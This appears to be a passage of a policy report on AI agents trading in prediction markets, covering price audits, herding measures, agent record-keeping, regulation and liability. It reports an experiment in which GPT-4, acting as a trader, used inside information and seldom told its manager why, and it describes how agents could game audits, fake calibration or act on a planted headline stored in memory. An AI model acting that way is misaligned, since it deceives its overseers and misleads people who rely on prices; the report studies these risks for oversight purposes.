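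Past jumps give more direct evidence. A reader can list every change of at least five points within an hour for which they can find no news, and measure how much of each had reversed a day and a week later. The midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the best price to use, because single trades can make a price seem to jump and reverse when nothing has changed. A reversal suggests that the jump carried little information. If the jump lasts, the trader may have known something, but the experiments with random bets on Manifold showed that uninformed changes can also last for weeks.

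A reader can use Qin and Yang's public archive of 1.2 billion Polymarket trades, which runs to April 2026, to check whether one account or hundreds caused a price jump. The reader must first remove the records that list one of Polymarket's own routing addresses in place of the trader, about 53% of the total. The archive also records whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, which is useful because a standard method of guessing this from price changes was right only 49.8% of the time, no better than chance.

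Comparing the price with one from a second market can help if the traders there are different and both contracts cover the same event and settle in the same way. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists how the main exchanges decide results. Because Kalshi and Polymarket do this differently, a gap between their prices can reflect different expectations about how each exchange will rule, rather than about the event. If the prices agree, it may be because bots trade between the exchanges.

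Forecasters who don't trade are a better comparison. A week before the midterms, Good Judgment's Superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket's price was 38%. By the day before the election, the forecast was 55% and the price was 53%, and the Democrat won. One race proves little, but a reader could collect many such gaps and check whether the price usually moves toward the forecast or the forecast toward the price.

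### What happens when a model fails

A reader can apply the method of the ChatGPT outage studies to a prediction market. The reader needs the times of the outage, usually available from the AI company's status page, and the market's trades and offers. A price that stays still during an outage isn't necessarily reliable, because there may be no traders left to move it.

This check has little power for a single contract, because outages are rare and short, and a quiet market may have only a few trades an hour even on a normal day. It works better across all the contracts on a subject, but it still can't distinguish traders' agents from people who use the same model for advice.

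### The 80-cent contract

The table shows what the hospital manager finds and how the estimate changes. The final column is the standard error in percentage points.

| Check | Finding | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | 72 of 100 similar contracts paid out, covering 40 drugs | 77% | 4 |
| Change of traders | Only 12 of the 40 drugs date from after AI agents took over | 77% | 6 |
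| Added value | A model that can't see the price says 70%, and the price's best weight is 0.3 | 72% | 6 |
| Independence | The error correlation between price and model is about 0.7 | 72% | 7 |
| Resistance | The price is cheap to move, and people who don't trade say 68% | 71% | 7 |
| Dependence | Trading fell 60% during an outage | 71% | 7 |

The manager starts with an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of 5 points because markets on different subjects have different biases. The track record of earlier contracts gives an estimate of 72%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The manager weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error and gets a combined estimate of 77%, with a standard error of 4 points.

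*Change of traders.* Twelve drugs are too few to show whether the AI agents are better or worse than earlier traders. The manager therefore leaves the estimate unchanged and adds another 5 points of possible error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 6 points. The 5 points are a judgment, and another manager might choose 3 or 10.

*Added value.* The manager has one model's forecasts for 60 settled drug approvals. The prices scored 0.165, the forecasts scored 0.157 and the average squared gap between them was 0.02, so the weight on the price is ½ − 0.008/0.04 = 0.3. Both scores beat the 0.21 from always forecasting the usual approval rate of 70%. The model now gives the new drug a 70% chance, and 23 of the 33 earlier drugs that it gave about that chance were approved. Combining this forecast with the price of 77% gives 0.3 × 77%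 + 0.7 × 70% = 72%. With only 60 results, the weight could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, but the price and the forecast are so close that the estimate would stay between 70% and 75%.

*Independence.* If a perfect forecaster would have scored about 0.13 on those approvals, the errors of the price and the model have a correlation of about 0.7, and together the two provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Because they probably share mistakes, the manager averages their forecasts of 77% and 70% and allows for a larger error. It would be a mistake to treat them as separate evidence. Someone who did so, starting from even odds, would multiply 3.3 to 1 by 2.3 to 1 and conclude that approval was 89% likely.

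*Resistance.* Ten days ago the price jumped from 72 cents to 82 in a few minutes, without any news, and two accounts did most of the buying. Based on the offers at the time, it took purchases of about 4,000 shares at an average of 75 cents, or $3,000, to move the price that far. If the true chance is 72%, the buyers can expect to lose only $120. They may have been manipulating the price or acting on information that others lacked. Using the old price of 72 cents instead of 80 would lower the final estimate by less than 2 points, because the price now has little weight in it.

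The approval trades at 79 cents on another exchange, but bots trade between the two exchanges, so the manager ignores that price. On a forecasting site where nobody bets, people put the chance at 68%. The manager gives their forecast a quarter of the weight, and the estimate becomes 71%.

*Dependence.* During a four-hour outage at one AI company, trades in drug approval contracts fell by 60%, and the gap between buying and selling prices grew from 2 cents to 6. With only one outage to go on, the timing could be a coincidence. These changes give the manager no reason to raise or lower the estimate, but they support the decision not to count the price as many separate opinions.

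The final estimate is 71%. Its standard error would be between 5 and 6 points if the errors in the price, the model and the human forecasts were unrelated, and about 10 points if they were all in the same direction. The manager settles on 7 points, so the plausible range is roughly 57% to 85%.

The original price of 80% is inside that range, so the audit doesn't prove it wrong, but 71% is a better number to plan with. If the hospital would prepare for the drug only when the chance was above 75%, the audit changes the decision. If preparing makes sense at any chance above 50%, the manager didn't need the audit, because both numbers lead to the same decision.

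### If agents learn which questions count

An audit becomes less accurate once the agents or their owners know how it works. Suppose auditors score only the 100 best-known contracts out of 1,000. Owners who want a good record would direct their agents' research to those contracts. If the Brier score is 0.10 on those 100 and 0.20 on the other 900, the auditors will report 0.10, while the average across all 1,000 is 0.19. Agents trained to do well in audits could learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

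The trading agents could also learn when auditors check prices. If every audit uses the price exactly seven days before settlement, prices may become unusually accurate on that day only. An auditor can guard against this by choosing both the contracts and the times at random, after the contracts have settled. Prices and results are usually public, so a reader can often score every contract, including any the agents neglected.

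Calibration is especially easy to fake. In the manager's record, 72 of 100 contracts priced at 0.80 paid out. Suppose someone finds 40 other contracts that are certain to pay out and holds their prices down at 0.80. The record is now 112 out of 140, or 80%, although each new price is 20 points too low. Holding the prices down costs the manipulator 20 cents for each share that other people buy, which may not be much in a quiet market. A reader could detect the trick with the Brier score, because each of these contracts scores 0.04 when it should have scored almost zero.

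The comparison with a single model can also mislead if the questions and answers are already public, because newer models may have learned the answers in training. The model will then look better at forecasting than it is, and the price will seem to add nothing. Each audit therefore needs new questions, with the model's forecasts saved before anyone knows the results.

Agents can also use a published audit to make prices more accurate. If the audit shows that contracts priced at 80 cents pay out only 72% of the time, agents can profit by selling them until the price falls to 72 cents. A reader who keeps subtracting 8 points after that will underestimate the probability.

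## What platforms and supervisors would need to record

The hospital manager could see that two accounts had pushed the drug contract from 72 cents to 82, but not why. The buyers may have had real information, relied on a false report or used the same model. Only the accounts' owners, the companies that supply their models and the exchange could find out which, and only if they kept the right records.

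### Why an agent traded

In their November 2026 survey of research on language-model trading agents, Ren and colleagues use an invented example to ask what a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline saying that the chipmaker Nvidia has received an upgrade, and it stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. On day 9, a loss prompts the firm to investigate.

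| Record | What it shows in the example |
|---|---|
| Sources read, with times | The original news feed never carried the headline |
| Changes to the agent's memory | The agent stored the belief on day 1 and used it on days 3 and 5 |
| Model, version, settings and prompt (the instructions it received) | Exactly what software was behind each order |
| Messages to other agents | An agent that analyzes news passed the belief to the one that trades |
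| Orders, with their purpose and approval | The day 5 order relied on the day 1 belief, and a manager approved it |
| The broker's own records | The firm holds 2,800 shares, while the agent's books show 3,000 |

An agent's own explanation of its trades is no substitute for these records, and neither is a log it can rewrite afterward. In one experiment in the survey, GPT-4 played a trader and learned inside information that it couldn't lawfully use. Most of the time it traded on the information anyway, and it seldom told its manager the true reason.

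Repeating the decision with the same inputs is a stronger check, but still imperfect. In a study with more than 4,700 reruns, the most capable models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. A different answer could also mean that the supplier has updated the model since the trade, so the record would need to include the model version.

Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They looked for dated inputs, the agent's reasoning, the purpose of each order, the model's version and any human intervention, and the best studies recorded three of the five. The classification is provisional because one person did it, often from summaries. It also covers only published research, and trading firms may keep fuller private records.

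### Coordination between firms

A price combines the trades of many firms, but the survey found no study that records coordination between firms in a live market. Studies that record messages between agents almost always do so inside one firm's system or a simulated market.

No single party holds all the evidence. A firm's logs can show that its agent read a false report at 10:02, but not that 300 agents at other firms read it in the same minute. The exchange has a record of every order on its platform, but not of what the agents read. A model's supplier may see prompts from many firms without knowing which ones led to trades. A supervisor would have to combine the three sets of records, which requires accurate timestamps and a way to match accounts across them.

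Even complete logs might not reveal coordination, because algorithms can learn to compete less aggressively without exchanging messages. Reading their stated reasoning may not help either. In a study of AI agents that set prices for sellers, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behavior still set prices above the competitive level.

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that supervisors are starting to use AI to monitor exposures and communication. But in one test in the survey, language models that monitored simulated traders relied partly on names that gave away each agent's role, and they did worse when researchers removed the names. A simpler program trained on labeled examples outperformed the language models.

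### Measuring herding

Supervisors could also look for agents that trade in the same direction more often than chance would explain. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced a standard measure of this in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices* (1992). For one contract in one period, it is

H = |p − p̄| − E|p − p̄|

Here p is the share of a group's active traders who are buying the contract, and p̄ is the group's average share of buyers across all contracts in that period. The last term is the average gap between p and p̄ that chance would produce if each trader decided independently. If they do, H should average about zero over many contracts.

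Suppose 40 AI agents trade a contract, and in a typical contract half of them buy. This time 28 buy and 12 sell, so p is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. Forty independent traders would produce an average gap of about 0.06, which leaves an H of 0.14. The table shows how the calculation changes if the supervisor also knows that 20 of the agents use the same model.

| Group | Buyers | Sellers | Gap | Gap expected by chance | H |
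|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 agents | 28 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 20 agents on one model | 18 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 20 agents on other models | 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

All the herding comes from agents that share a model, which nobody could tell from the trades alone. A supervisor with this information could also check whether H rises after a supplier releases a new version.

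The measure can't show whether agents traded alike because they copied each other, shared a mistake or responded correctly to the same news. It ignores the size of trades and counts one owner with 20 accounts as 20 traders who agree. It may also miss a panic in which agents all sell and then buy back within the same period.

H also misses two problems that matter especially with AI agents. First, if agents buy "yes" 80% of the time in every contract, p̄ is 0.80 and H is close to zero, although every price may be too high. This could happen, because the three models in Spiro's study all overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Second, with an automatic market maker, one copy's trade can leave the other copies no reason to trade, so the trading record doesn't show that they agreed.

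According to Ren and colleagues, no study they reviewed has applied the measure to live trading by AI agents. They suggest starting with public competitions in which agents trade on a blockchain, where anyone can verify the trades.

### Disclosing which models trade

Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider disclosing model provenance, meaning which models their traders use. An exchange could ask each owner for the model and version behind an account, then publish each model's share of trading.

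Owners could reasonably object that their choice of model is a trade secret, especially if they have spent money adapting it. Full disclosure would also help attackers, who could design a false report to fool the most common model. Publishing only totals would reduce both problems, though in a small market even totals might reveal what one large trader uses.

False declarations are hard to detect because an owner can reach a model through a reseller or rename a modified copy, and the exchange sees only the orders. Even honest labels can mislead, since models from different companies sometimes make nearly identical mistakes. The exchange could test for this by giving agents the same practice questions and comparing their mistakes, but owners could submit one agent for the test and trade with another. Disclosure also wouldn't cover people who trade by hand on a chatbot's advice, and asking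 them about their private conversations would be intrusive.

### Publishing the effective number of forecasters

Begin and colleagues also want platforms to monitor the effective number of forecasters. A newsroom could then report that a price came from 4,000 accounts that together provided about as much independent information as three forecasters.

The figure would be hard to calculate because it requires forecasts from many agents on the same questions, and a trade shows only that an agent thought the price was too high or too low. The exchange would have to collect forecasts separately, wait for the results and weight the agents by how much money they trade. The figure also depends heavily on how the exchange defines an error, as the audit of the drug contract showed.

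An exchange could meet a published target for the effective number, and so look diverse, by admitting agents that trade at random. Random answers raise the effective number without adding information. The exchange should therefore publish accuracy alongside the effective number, with a range for each, and probably for whole subjects instead of single contracts.

### Limiting one model's share

An exchange could go further and cap the share of trading by agents on any one model. Begin and colleagues measured correlations of 0.68 between copies of a model and 0.40 between models from different families, which give a rough idea of the benefit. If m models have equal shares of the money and each has many copies, the effective number of forecasters is 1/(0.40 + 0.28/m).

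| Cap on one model's share | Models needed | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None, and one model does all the trading | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 |

Even a strict cap would add less than one independent forecaster. A mix of two models did slightly better in tests than the figure in the table, performing like about 2.2 independent forecasters, but the correlation between different models still limits the gain. The calculation also assumes that all models are equally accurate, whereas a real cap would push some owners toward less accurate ones.

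A cap on each model's trading seems the weakest of these proposals. It could keep information out of the price. If a shop owner's agent has the shop's daily sales figures but its model has already reached the limit, the exchange would turn the agent away, and the price would not reflect those figures. A cap also needs reliable labels, so it has all the problems of disclosure and gives owners a stronger reason to lie.

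### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically, usually after a large price move. In the crashes that Wang and Saxena simulated, faster halts helped but the existing US pause did not. Many firms may not be ready to stop their own agents. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

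Trading halts suit sudden crashes better than the slow, shared errors that can keep a price wrong for months. In a prediction market, they can also block a price change that should happen. A contract should jump from 50 cents to 95 when a court announces its ruling, and a halt would leave the public with the old price just when it is most out of date. A manipulator might also trigger a halt to freeze a false price while television channels are showing it. Exchanges could reduce this risk by publishing no price during a halt, or by clearly marking the last price as suspended.

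### Identity rules for agents

Another option is to make every trading agent traceable to a person or company. An exchange could then count 1,000 accounts with one owner as one trader, and a supervisor would know whose records to request.

Technology that ties an order to its approval exists, at least as a prototype. In a design by Ren and colleagues, the agent can only propose a trade. Separate software checks the agent's identity, its limits and any approvals, then issues a single-use permit for that exact trade. In tests with 36 unauthorized requests, an agent without this protection accepted all of them, and one with the rules written in its prompt accepted 20. The new design accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades. The design establishes who authorized a trade, but not whether the trade was sensible.

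Privacy is a serious concern, particularly on public blockchains. If an exchange published the owner of a wallet, anyone could look up every bet that person had made with it. People with sensitive but lawful knowledge might then stop trading, and the price would no longer reflect what they know. The exchange could verify identities privately and give supervisors access when they have a specific reason. But some agent owners would still borrow other people's accounts, move to an exchange that doesn't verify identities, or have a person click "approve" on every trade so that the trades no longer count as an agent's.

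### What authorities require

Financial authorities have warned about AI agents more often than they have made rules for them. The table follows Ren and colleagues' summary of the main texts.

| Text | Status | What it means for trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Binding since 2018 | Investment firms must test and monitor their algorithms, keep records and be able to shut them off |
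| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on brokers' records | Current version binding since January 2023 | Brokers must store electronic records so that nobody can change them without a trace |
| EU AI Act | Binding in stages | High-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, but the list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading |
| Bank of England principles for banks' models | Supervisory expectation since May 2024 | Banks should manage the risks of any model that informs business decisions, including AI |
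| Report by FINRA, which oversees US brokers | Supervisory expectation, December 2025 | Firms should test and monitor agents and keep people in charge |
| Briefing by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Supervisory expectation, February 2026 | A firm stays fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others |
| US bank regulators' guidance on models | Revised April 2026 | Leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope |

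The binding rules predate the spread of AI agents. They apply to many of the agents' orders, but neither the SEC rule nor the AI Act makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. No text in the survey prescribes a format for agents' records or gives examiners a method for testing an agent's account of its own decision.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities but can't bind them, listed correlated trading among the risks of AI in November 2024. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI traders with similar positions could amplify shocks. A year later it told Parliament that it was working with other countries to simulate AI agents herding under stress. Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June 2026 about herding by AI agents.

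The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, is still asking whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone, and its October 2026 forum included a panel on the question. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) noted that the agenda proposed no new rule. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that Hong Kong's securities regulator plans guidance that would keep people accountable for what agents do.

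None of the texts in the table requires an exchange to tell the public which models produce its prices or how independent those models are. Most of the texts also apply only to financial firms, so they don't cover a website that publishes average ratings.

### Who answers for a misleading price

In the earlier example, agents with 40% of the money believe a false report and push a 50-cent contract to 62 cents. Suppose 400 people each own one of those agents, and a hospital makes a bad decision because of the price. Each agent raised the price by about 0.03 cents. Its purchase was lawful, and it was reasonable given what the agent had read.

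If someone planted the report, that person is the obvious one to blame. But the reporter may have made an honest mistake, or the agents may have misread a true story in the same way. ESMA's position makes each firm responsible for its own agent's trades, so a firm can't blame its supplier, but it doesn't make any firm responsible for the combined effect of all the agents' trades. If one owner had stayed out, the price would have been almost the same. The owners lose money on their mistake when the contract settles, but none of that money goes to the hospital.

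Checking each agent more carefully may not prevent this. Ren and colleagues describe lending simulations in which every AI agent passed its own fairness test, but the agents together disadvantaged one group of borrowers. Someone therefore has to be responsible for checking the agents' combined effects.

The model's developer could correct all 400 agents with one change. But developers can't anticipate every misreading, and they may not know that customers are using the model to trade. The case against a developer is much stronger if someone reported the error and the developer did nothing.

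The exchange has the best view of the market, and it may also sell the price to news organizations as a measure of what people think. Both are good reasons to require it to measure how concentrated its traders are and tell the buyers of its data. Making it pay damages whenever a price misleads someone would go too far, because a 62-cent price isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen, and an exchange that feared lawsuits would avoid the uncertain questions on which forecasts are most useful. News organizations have a smaller duty, to pass on what the exchange discloses and not to describe 400 copies of one model as a crowd.

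Better records would often change who is answerable. An investigator could find a planted report by checking the sources the agents read, a shared misreading by testing the model, or a secret agreement by reading messages between firms. Without this evidence, the investigator would see only 400 lawful purchases in each case.
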